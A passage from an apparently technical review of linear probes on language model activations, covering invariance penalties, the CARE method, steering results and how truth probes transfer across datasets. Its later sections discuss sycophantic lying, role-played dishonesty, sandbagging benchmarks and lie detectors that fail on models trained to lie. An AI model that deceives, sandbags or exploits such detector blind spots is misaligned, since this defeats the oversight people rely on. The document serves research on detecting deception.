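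In the last row, g_c is the rate at which L_c changes when one multiplies all the probe's scores by a common factor. If g_c is zero, no rescaling of the scores would improve the probe in context c.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates IRM with an example in which Y depends on X₁, and X₂ depends on Y. Predicting Y from both gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one context and 0.95 in another, because the noise differs. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both. IRM looks for features like X₁, for which the same classifier is best in every context. The full search is hard to compute, so in practice people use the penalty on g_c.

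*From Objectives to What Models Learn* works out this penalty for a single feature with weight β. The 2026 paper *From Objectives to What Models Learn* gives

g_c = −a_c·β + q_c·β²

where a_c measures how strongly the feature goes with the label in context c, and q_c is the feature's average square. This is zero if β = a_c/q_c, the best weight for that context. A feature whose best weight is the same everywhere therefore passes without penalty. But β = 0 passes too, so a strong penalty can push a probe towards ignoring useful features.

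*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduces V-REx, first considers the worst case over combinations of the context losses, allowing some negative weights. GroupDRO is the special case without negative weights, so the two methods differ in the same way as maximin aggregation and the full decomposition by Piratla and colleagues. V-REx replaces the worst case with a penalty on the variance of the losses across contexts. Its main weakness is that it can't distinguish a context the probe fits badly from one that is inherently noisy, so when some contexts are noisier, it can equalise the losses by making predictions worse in the others.

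### Where the penalties fail

All these methods depend on the training contexts differing in the right way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a spurious feature looks invariant if no context changes its relation to the label. The text classification experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) therefore used training contexts in which the strength of the spurious correlation varied.

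The number of contexts also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a linear predictor v satisfies IRM's condition if v·∇L_c(v) = 0 in each context, where ∇L_c is the gradient of the loss. Two contexts therefore give only two equations for thousands of coordinates. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a result that IRM's linear guarantee needs more contexts than spurious features, and that the method can fail catastrophically with fewer. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) extends the problem to V-REx with non-linear predictors, by constructing a bad predictor that matches the best invariant one on all but a fraction p of the training examples. The variance of its error rates is at most p²/4, so V-REx barely penalizes it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a simple case in which IRM picks an invariant predictor that does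 worse on new contexts than another one. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives the more basic explanation that a label carries only a few bits, and so provides little information about which features a classifier used to produce it.

Tests on images have been discouraging. In one benchmark, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts the label better than its shape does, and the test set reverses the relation between colour and label. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies of 21.1% for pooled training, 21.5% for IRM, 21.2% for GroupDRO and 20.3% for V-REx. The paper's own method reached 59.9%.

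The choice of λ may explain some of these failures. On the same kind of data, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found that V-REx made a network ignore colour only when the penalty was strong enough to raise the loss in the training contexts. Anyone who tunes λ for accuracy in those contexts would pick a weaker penalty. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings like λ. It compared methods on seven image datasets under equal conditions and found that carefully tuned pooled training matched the best of them.

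A further problem arises for concept directions when the context itself predicts the label. Suppose 95% of the examples in context B are positive and 95% of those in A are negative, and a probe's score depends only on the context. The probe gives every example in B a score of 2.94 and every example in A a score of −2.94, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 5%. The loss is 0.20 in both contexts, so the variance is zero and the worst loss equals the average. The scores also have the best possible scale in each context, so g_c is zero. All three methods therefore rate this probe at least as well as any other with the same average loss.

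The formal definition of IRM has the same gap. It requires the label to depend on a feature in the same way in all contexts, but only at feature values that occur in more than one context. If the feature is the context itself, no value occurs in more than one context, so the requirement holds trivially.

GroupDRO can avoid this problem if the groups are combinations of label and context, as they are in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The probe that detects only the context would then have a loss of 3.0 on the positives in A, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, minimising the worst loss amounts to minimising some weighted sum of the group losses, so this version of GroupDRO is a form of the reweighted pooling described earlier, with weights that adapt during training.

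GroupDRO also needs strong regularisation. A model that fits every training example perfectly has no loss in any group, so there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed them on land. With a strong penalty on the weights, accuracy in the worst group was 84.6% for GroupDRO and 21.3% for pooled training. On a dataset of faces, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both methods with ordinary settings. With the strong penalty, it rose to 86.7% for GroupDRO and fell to 37.8% for pooled training. Linear probes have the same problem whenever activations have more dimensions than there are training examples.

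### CARE: a shared direction and one residual per context

A single direction loses any information that the contexts encode differently. Karlekar and colleagues propose Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), which keeps that information. In CARE, each training example has an activation h, a label y and a context z.

1. It learns one vector w₀ for all contexts and one vector w_z for each context.
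2. It removes from w_z the part that lies along w₀. What remains is the context's residual, which is perpendicular to w₀.
3. It scales w₀ and each residual to length one, which gives v₀ and r_z.
4. It scores an example from context z as c = v₀·h + r_z·h + b, using only that context's residual.

The joint loss is the logistic loss of this combined score, averaged over contexts. An optional second loss applies the same logistic loss to r_z·h alone, so that each residual has to carry some information about the label. CARE can also add a penalty modelled on V-REx, IRM or GroupDRO, which it computes from the shared score v₀·h + b′.

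After training, v₀ can be used alone (the shared form) or together with r_z, the residual for the example's context (the combined form). The shared form works when the context is unknown or new. Interventions move activations along whichever directions the chosen form uses.

CARE resembles the decomposition by Piratla and colleagues, who discard the specific parts after training. CARE also differs in its losses, since basic CARE has no separate loss on the shared score. It trains the shared direction only through the combined score, in which v₀ and the residual always have equal weight.

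### What the theory guarantees

Karlekar and colleagues prove that CARE finds the right directions under certain conditions. In context c, activations follow

h = y·s_c + noise, with s_c = v* + γ·v_c

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is normal with the same variance along every axis. The vectors v* and v_c have length one, and each v_c is perpendicular to v*. The factor γ is greater than 1, so the specific part is longer than the shared one. Some weighted sum of the v_c, with weights that add up to one, must also equal zero. With unlimited data and a suitable balance between the joint loss and the residual loss, CARE returns exactly v* as the shared direction and the v_c as residuals.

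The proof depends on z_c = v₀·s_c, the amount of s_c that the shared direction captures. Since the residual can capture the rest, both losses depend only on z_c. As z_c increases past 1, the joint loss falls and the residual loss rises. With the right weights, the total loss is lowest at exactly z_c = 1, and v* is the only unit vector that gives z_c = 1 in every context. Those weights depend on γ and the noise, which one wouldn't know in advance.

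These conditions also favour simpler methods. In this model, s_c is half the difference in means. The vector v* is the shortest combination of the s_c with weights that add up to one, so the full decomposition by Piratla and colleagues would also recover it. With only two contexts, the conditions force v_A and v_B to be exact opposites, so plain averaging also gives v*.

The model also leaves out the correlation between label and context that the experiments test. It has balanced labels in every context and no distance between the contexts, so the term that makes pooling fail under such a correlation is zero. The theorem shows that CARE can separate shared from context-specific directions, but not that it can ignore this correlation.

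### Results when the correlation changes

Karlekar and colleagues tested the concepts of grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. For grammatical number, the contexts were simple sentences and relative clauses. For harmful requests, they were plain prompts and "adversarial" ones that used role-play or obscure wording. For toxicity, they were eight target groups.

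In the first two tasks, the context matched the label in 95% of the training examples. The test sets had the same correlation, none, or the reverse. In the toxicity task, one group made up 65% of the training data and the other seven made up 5% each, while the test sets used other mixes of groups. The researchers chose all settings on validation data with the same mix as the training data, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

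They measured interventions by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the original continuation, such as a refusal of a harmful request, divided by that of the opposite continuation after the intervention. A ratio below 1 means the intervention made the opposite continuation more likely than the original, and lower is better. The table gives the results for harmful requests in Gemma-2B.

| Method | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, no correlation | Accuracy, reversed | Likelihood ratio, reversed |
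|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% | 0.044 |
| Pooled logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% | 0.81 |
| IRM | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% | 1.72 |
| V-REx | 94.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% | 1.53 |
| GroupDRO | 94.3% | 71.1% | 47.1% | 1.46 |
| CARE, shared | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% | 0.010 |
| CARE, combined | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% | 0.006 |

IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO barely differ from pooled logistic regression, as one would expect if they had all found a probe that mainly detects the prompt style. The GroupDRO baseline grouped examples by context rather than by combination of label and context, so it could not single out the rare examples.

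When the correlation reverses, the combined form of CARE is slightly less accurate than either pooled method. A likely reason is that a residual applies to only one context, so it can encode the fact that most adversarial prompts in the training data were harmful, which helps only while that remains true. The shared form was much safer here for reading a concept under a changed correlation, though less accurate on the original mix.

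The other settings varied more. The next table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed, next to the best of the seven baseline scores.

| Concept, model and layer | Best baseline | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2, layer 10 | 22.3% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Number, GPT-2, layer 11 | 41.5% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Number, Gemma-2B, layer 10 | 10.9% | 68.5% | 12.8% |
| Number, Ministral-3B, layer 10 | 9.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
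| Harm, Gemma-2B, layer 10 | 47.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 33.6% | 44.5% | 42.0% |
| Harm, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 40.8% | 51.5% | 47.3% |

The shared direction beat every baseline in all seven rows, but in Qwen it was no better than guessing. Gains on toxicity were smaller. In Ministral-3B, the shared direction averaged 79.0% on the seven mixes that focused on another group, compared with 75.6% for V-REx.

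One of CARE's two forms was the most accurate probe in 28 of the 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test set, by a statistically significant margin. One of them also had the lowest likelihood ratio in 19 combinations, and the pooled difference in means had the lowest in the other 11. These totals count whichever form did better, but someone using CARE has to choose a form beforehand, and the table shows how much worse the results can be with the wrong one.

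The combined form's intervention results may partly reflect a larger change to the activations. It moves them along two perpendicular directions, each at the strength the other methods use for one, so when it adds vectors, the total change is about 1.4 times as long. The larger change can't be the whole explanation, because a two-stage baseline that also used two directions did much worse. That baseline first trained a pooled logistic regression and then added context corrections, and its likelihood ratio in Gemma-2B was 1.41.

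Interventions can also succeed with a direction that doesn't isolate the concept. In GPT-2 at layer 10, the pooled difference in means classified only 6.0% of the reversed examples correctly, but its likelihood ratio of 0.31 was the best of any method. At layer 9 of the same model, the pooled difference in means also raised the share of toxic continuations from 20.0% to 90.6%, compared with 57.2% for CARE's combined form. In Ministral-3B, CARE produced the higher share, 50.0% compared with 45.0% for the difference in means.

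### New contexts and the swap test

Karlekar and colleagues also tested the toxicity probes under a shift other than a changed correlation, using five groups that were absent from training, such as Muslims and people with mental disabilities. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer and was best in 11 of the 15 individual comparisons.

The test for harmful requests used 400 prompts from a separate dataset, WildGuard, split evenly between harmless and harmful prompts and between plain and adversarial ones. In Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best baseline and 64.7% for CARE's combined form. The two forms had almost the same likelihood ratio, 0.0108 and 0.0102. In Qwen, the shared direction led the best baseline by only about 3 points at each layer. WildGuard has no correlation between label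 and style, so any method that ignores the correlation in the training data also has an advantage on this test.

The swap test checks whether the residuals contain part of the concept. It scores each example with the residual from a different context and measures how far accuracy drops. If the shared direction contains the whole concept, accuracy should not drop.

To check the test, the researchers built artificial data with known directions, using real GPT-2 activations as noise. They trained under a strong label-context correlation and tested with it reversed. Swapping hardly hurt performance when only the shared direction carried the concept, and hurt it modestly when both the shared and context-specific parts helped. It hurt performance a lot when the specific part partly opposed the shared one or when the two contexts had conflicting directions.

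The accuracies from this experiment show when residuals are worth having:

| How the data encode the concept | Pooled difference in means | Pooled logistic regression | CARE with the V-REx penalty, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction only | 83.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Shared and specific parts | 90.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Specific part opposes the shared one | 55.8% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Conflicting directions | 30.3% | 54.1% | 96.4% |

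CARE had a clear advantage only when the contexts conflicted. In the first two cases, pooled logistic regression handled the reversed correlation as well as CARE did. It performed very differently on the real grammatical-number data, which also came from GPT-2.

### How much do the context labels contribute?

Karlekar and colleagues ran one experiment that is relevant to why CARE works. They flipped a share of the context labels at random, retrained CARE on grammatical number, and tested it with the correlation reversed. When half the labels are flipped, the labels carry no information about the context.

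In Ministral-3B, the shared direction scored 77.6% with correct labels, 72.4% with 30% of them flipped (the lowest score), and 75.0% with half flipped. In GPT-2, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0%. Pooled logistic regression scored 7.2% and 19.2% in the main experiment. Karlekar and colleagues conclude that CARE is robust to label errors. But if random labels work about as well as real ones, most of the advantage over pooling on this task must come from something other than the labels' accuracy.

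The pooled probes may have stopped training too early. On test data with the original correlation, a probe that recognises only the type of sentence would score about 95%. Logistic regression scored 92.5–94.4%, so it had apparently learned little else. CARE's shared direction scored 99.0–99.7% in three of the four settings, so it must also classify most of the rare examples correctly. Tuning selected the highest available learning rate for logistic regression in all ten settings, which suggests that faster or longer training could have helped. CARE's fixed-length vectors may simply make the rare examples easier to fit.

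To settle this, one could train a single fixed-length direction on the pooled data in the same way as CARE, or train logistic regression until it fits the rare examples. The flipping experiment covered only grammatical number in two models, so context labels may matter more for harmful requests or toxicity.

It is also unclear how much each part of CARE contributes. On validation data with the same correlation as the training data, the shared direction had an average accuracy of 79.4% with the joint loss alone and 83.5% with the residual loss added. Yet tuning switched off the residual loss in six of the ten settings. In another setting, GPT-2 at layer 11, tuning switched off the joint loss, so the shared direction was trained with the residual loss and a GroupDRO-style penalty. That direction still scored 82.6% when the correlation was reversed.

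On the same kind of data, the shared direction averaged 84.5% without a penalty. The GroupDRO-style penalty raised this by about 5 points and the V-REx penalty by about 3.5, while the IRM penalty lowered it by about 13. The IRM penalty measures whether rescaling the scores would reduce the loss, but CARE's shared direction has a fixed length, so training may have to turn it away from the concept to get scores of the right scale.

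The baselines include neither plain averaging of the context directions nor pooling with equal weight for each combination of label and context. Either method would have removed the gap between contexts with almost no downside.

Averaging would have been feasible on these data, though noisy. If half the prompts in the Gemma experiment were harmful, each context had roughly ten training examples of its rarer label. At the noise level used earlier (T = 5), the average of the two context directions would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the shared direction if the contexts agree. If each context's specific part has the same length as the shared part, the cosine would be about 0.75. It is therefore unclear whether CARE's 81.5% exceeds what such an average would achieve, but this could be tested on the activations already collected.

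## Truthfulness: separate probes and jointly trained probes

Truthfulness is a useful test case because labelled data exist for many contexts, including different topics, sentence forms, kinds of question and kinds of lying. Probes trained on one dataset often fail on others, and probes trained on many datasets usually do better. But the better probes may combine several context-specific directions instead of finding something all contexts share. Success on contexts left out of the training data is therefore stronger evidence of a shared direction than success on contexts included in it.

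### Statements and their negations

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, which are small neural networks, to recognise true statements from a model's activations, and found that the probes worked on topics absent from training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B and got accuracies of 69–97% on unseen topics. When they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–56%, and five of the six probes did worse than chance.

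Adding negated statements about one topic to the training data raised accuracy on negations about another topic only to 53–63%. In one of these tests, the training data had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones. Pooling weights each context by its share of the data, so the negations had little influence. Weighting the two kinds of statement equally might have worked better.

Marks and Tegmark found more transfer with linear probes. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. However, truth moved activations in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13B model, and in a common direction in the 70B model. The directions for statements about cities and their negations changed similarly across the layers of the 13B model,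 from opposite in early layers to perpendicular and then aligned in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features, truth and one that reverses under negation, such as the word association described earlier. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the second feature. Consistent with this, adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements improved accuracy even on datasets with a quite different structure.

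The effect on behaviour was less consistent. On the earlier scale, where 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true, adding negated city statements raised the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model. With balanced labels and datasets of equal size, averaging the separate directions would have given the same directions as pooling the data.

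Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the two-feature explanation into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement in dataset i as

a ≈ μ_i + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ_i is the dataset's mean activation, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a "polarity-sensitive" direction, along which true statements lie further than false ones if affirmative but less far if negated. Both vectors are fit by least squares, using equal numbers of statements from each dataset.

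This procedure is closely related to averaging. Under the formula, the true mean minus the false mean is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Averaging the two cancels t_P and leaves 2·t_G. If labels are balanced in every dataset, the least-squares estimate of t_G is exactly half the average of the context directions.

In Yang and colleagues' terms, t_G is the shared part and t_P is the interaction. The affirmative and negated directions therefore have a positive cosine if t_G is longer than t_P and a negative one if it is shorter. The change that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers is consistent with t_G growing relative to t_P.

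Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions in LLaMA3-8B on all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. After they centred each dataset, t_G was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data. A classifier built on these directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies the model produced in more realistic scenarios.

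How badly a separate probe fails on negations also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on those statements' negations. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.5, which the paper counts as success, on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This threshold is low, but in the formula above it is the point where t_G becomes longer than t_P.

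### From one dataset to forty

*How well do truth probes generalise?* studied 1,500 probes across 18 datasets that differ in more than negation, ranging from simple statements to reading comprehension and product reviews. It compared each probe's accuracy on a test dataset with that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of all the probes kept more than 80% of this reference accuracy. The best probe, a difference in means from a single dataset, kept 92.8% on average.

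These percentages make transfer look better than it is, because guessing also keeps much of the reference accuracy. On questions with two answers, guessing is right 50% of the time, which is 56% of a reference accuracy of 90%. Most tests also compared answers to the same question, so a difference in baseline between datasets could not lower the score. This may be one reason subtracting each question's mean before training made so little difference to logistic regression. Transfer was best between datasets from the same earlier paper, and those datasets had similar prompts.

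Each of these probes was trained on a single dataset. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether pooling datasets helps. They grouped 49 datasets into 17 tasks, using 14 tasks (41 datasets) for training and the other three (eight datasets) for testing. The test tasks were answering short factual questions, completing sentences and summarising. The probes classified supplied answers as correct or incorrect, using the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat instead of the residual stream.

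The table gives the average accuracy on the eight test datasets.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset (TruthfulQA) | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Pooling many datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks by more than 14 points. It was also more accurate than asking the model whether the answer was correct, which gave 64.8%. Cross-task accuracy using the difference in means was even higher in two other models, at 73.9% in LLaMA2-13b-chat and 77.1% in Mistral-7B.

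As the last row shows, adding the test dataset to the other training tasks raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 10 points, but raised the accuracy of the difference in means by only one. The pooled difference in means is mostly a weighted average of dataset directions, so one more dataset among dozens barely changes it. Logistic regression can use axes that matter only for the added dataset. Researchers who test a jointly trained classifier only on datasets it was trained on may therefore mistake dataset-specific knowledge for a general direction.

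The variety of training datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The earlier formula for noisy averages predicts this. If the context-specific parts are as long as the shared part and T = 5, the average over 41 datasets has a cosine of 0.97 with the shared direction when each dataset has ten examples, and 0.99 when each has 800. The direction from a single dataset with 800 examples has a cosine of only 0.70.

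Some of the transfer could come from probes detecting who wrote an answer rather than whether it is correct. For many datasets, Liu and colleagues took the correct answers from the original data and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the false ones. When they fine-tuned the whole model on all the datasets, its accuracy was 96–99% at telling correct summaries from false ones but only 70–77% on two sets of trivia questions, so the summaries probably contained an easy cue.

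The three sentence-completion datasets are less prone to this problem because their wrong answers were already part of the data. On these datasets, probes trained on other tasks averaged 66% with logistic regression and 68% with the difference in means. Most of the transfer therefore remains, but the probes are far from reliable detectors.

### Nearly perpendicular probes across tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, questions about a passage, biology and maths. The models answered the questions themselves, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The researchers then trained a logistic regression for each dataset. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, at the end of the answer.

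Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The main exception was the pair trained on two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. When a penalty set most weights to zero, the probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their remaining coordinates. A probe trained on pooled data from six tasks had a substantially lower AUROC on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more complex set of nonlinear probes did no better.

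The low cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. Under the shared-plus-specific model, two directions have a cosine of 0.5 when their shared and specific parts are equally long. Logistic regression weights are also noisy, and the earlier estimate of the cosine between weights fitted to two separate samples of the same task was only about 0.3. Similarly, if several coordinates contain the same information, the sparse probes' penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may keep a different one in each task.

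Azizian and colleagues also looked for the best weighted sum of the six other probes, choosing the weights with labels from the target task. It did worse than the target's own probe, so they concluded that the target direction lies outside the space the others span. But the combination would do worse even if all tasks shared a direction, as long as each task also had a specific part. In the shared-plus-specific model with equal parts, the best combination of six context directions has a cosine of 0.65 with the seventh. The experiment therefore shows that tasks have specific parts, but it would show that they share nothing only if the combination performed at chance.

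Azizian and colleagues also added up the seven separate probes and compared the sum with one probe trained on all seven tasks. The two performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the separate probes did on their own tasks. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. However, directions cancel only if they point in opposite ways, and adding up seven identical directions would not have hurt performance at all. The result is more useful as a direct comparison of averaging and pooling, since a sum has the same direction as an average. The choice between them made little difference when every task was in the training data.

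The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Azizian and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that a pooled probe does worse on a task left out of its training data than a probe whose training data included that task. Liu and colleagues emphasised that the pooled probe still did much better than a probe trained on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues emphasised the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues also used far more training datasets, and the two studies probed different activations.

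The threshold was also a problem for practical use. Azizian and colleagues found that activations cluster more clearly by task than by correctness. On unseen tasks, their pooled probes accepted 34% of incorrect answers on average, with an 80th percentile of 69%. A stricter method of setting the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

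To reconcile the positive and negative results, Ying and colleagues propose that a model contains several truth directions, some of which work in every domain, some in a few, and some in only one. If so, a probe's failure to transfer would show that it missed the general directions, not that none exist.

They built datasets for five types of truth:

- **Definitional**, such as "A triangle has three sides".
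- **Empirical**, such as the boiling point of water.
- **Logical**, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C".
- **Fictional**, such as who carried the One Ring in Tolkien's novels.
- **Ethical**, which concerns whether an action is generally recognised as right or wrong.

They added two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science questions to find out which answers it believed. They then repeated each question with an invented expert's biography and preferred answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model gave up its original answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest case, the expert preferred the answer the model already believed.

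In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because they violated that expectation. Three existing benchmarks on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lying brought the total to ten domains.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, logistic regression probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on. They transferred well among the five types of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

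A probe trained on all ten domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that the separate probes had failed to find it.

It is hard to say what this direction would represent. It might represent a more abstract form of honesty, or it might combine several directions, each of which separates honest from dishonest cases in different domains. It can't represent literal truth, because in the expectation-inverted dataset it has to rank false statements above true ones. It also can't simply represent whether the model does what the user expects, because in the sycophancy dataset the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest cases.

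The distance between sycophancy and other kinds of truth also seems to depend on how developers trained the model. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four factual types, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had learned only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The cosine between the directions was also lower in the chat models. The same change appeared in two Qwen models, but only with stronger regularisation.

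Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. It also matters for building probes, because a direction shared across contexts in a base model may be less shared after further training.

### Removing directions in stages

To find directions at both ends of the range, Ying and colleagues used a method they call Stratified INLP. It builds on iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and so on. Their version works in stages:

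1. Train probes on all domains together and remove five directions in turn.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as the factual ones, to remove what only those domains share.
3. Train probes on each domain alone, using the activations that remain, and extract four more directions per domain.

The first direction from stage 1 was accurate in every domain, from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well. The directions from stage 3 were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others.

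Stage 3 is good evidence for domain-specific directions. Stage 1 adds less evidence than it seems to, because ten domains with nothing in common could give the same results. As shown earlier, a sum of perpendicular domain-specific directions can work in every domain. If each domain has several such directions, one can remove the first sum and build another from the remaining directions.

Stage 3 would also give much the same results. Suppose each domain's direction separates its true and false examples by 1 unit. Removing the sum of the ten directions leaves a part of each one that separates its own domain by 0.9 and every other domain by −0.1. This remaining part would seem specific to its domain, even though the direction removed first was a sum of unrelated parts.

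### Erasing one type of truth

Ying and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives better evidence of partial sharing. They used LEACE, which changes activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen label. They erased one type of truth at a time, trained new probes on each domain, and tested each probe on the other domains.

Probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own data after one domain's truth direction was erased, so no single direction carries truth everywhere. But the erasure affected transfer between those other domains, with some probes still transferring well to certain domains but failing completely on others. This would not have happened if the domains had nothing in common, so at least some of what those domains share must also be present in the erased domain. Each probe was tested on domains it had not seen, so a combination of separately learned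 directions can't explain the transfer.

To estimate how widely the directions are shared, Ying and colleagues divided the activation space into hypothetical subspaces, one for every possible group of domains. They then looked for the smallest set of subspaces that would explain the transfer results before and after erasure. The method assigned most of the capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains. However, this estimate depends on the penalty for each subspace, which is the same whether one domain uses it or six do, so the method favours shared subspaces whenever the data fit either explanation.

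### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then tested whether steering with these directions affects the answers of a smaller model, Llama-8B. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how much steering changed the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

The 14 domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease). The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The useful specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong one more.

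The specific directions had an advantage in this test because many of them came from datasets of facts, and the test questions were also about facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues therefore suspect that the general direction mixes variation related to facts with variation related to sycophancy. They also allow that it may be a combination of specific directions. Steering with the average of the 14 directions would have shown whether the harm came from joint training or from combining domains by any method, but they did not test this.

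### Results from held-out domains

The evidence for a general truth direction looks different in tests on new domains than in tests on new examples from the training domains.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Affirmative and negated statements | New topics, and statements with "and" or "or" | Works well |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets from 14 tasks | Three new tasks | 69–70% accuracy |
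| Azizian and colleagues | Six tasks | A seventh task | Well below the task's own probe |
| Ying and colleagues | One of five truth types | The other types | Works well |
| Ying and colleagues | Four factual types | Sycophantic lying in chat models | AUROC 0.59 and 0.62 |
| Ying and colleagues | All ten domains | New examples from the same ten | About as good as the best separate probes |

The first five rows suggest that many kinds of factual statement share a direction, which transfers less well to new tasks and poorly to sycophantic lying. Only the last row suggests a direction that covers all the domains, and it is also the only row where the training data included every test domain. Training on nine of the ten domains and testing on the tenth would be more informative. If the AUROC on sycophantic lying rose well above 0.6 with no sycophancy in the training data, the result would be hard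 to explain as a sum of domain-specific directions.

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase prompting the model to think about truths and lies in the conversation improved transfer significantly. The phrase makes the contexts more alike where the probe reads the activations, so it can help without changing how the training data is combined.

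*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes and two other detectors on prompt-induced lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to lie, after checking in the models' written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models, so doing well across many models doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch a new kind of lying. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the checks had selected models whose beliefs were readable in that reasoning.

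### Truth or the model's own judgement

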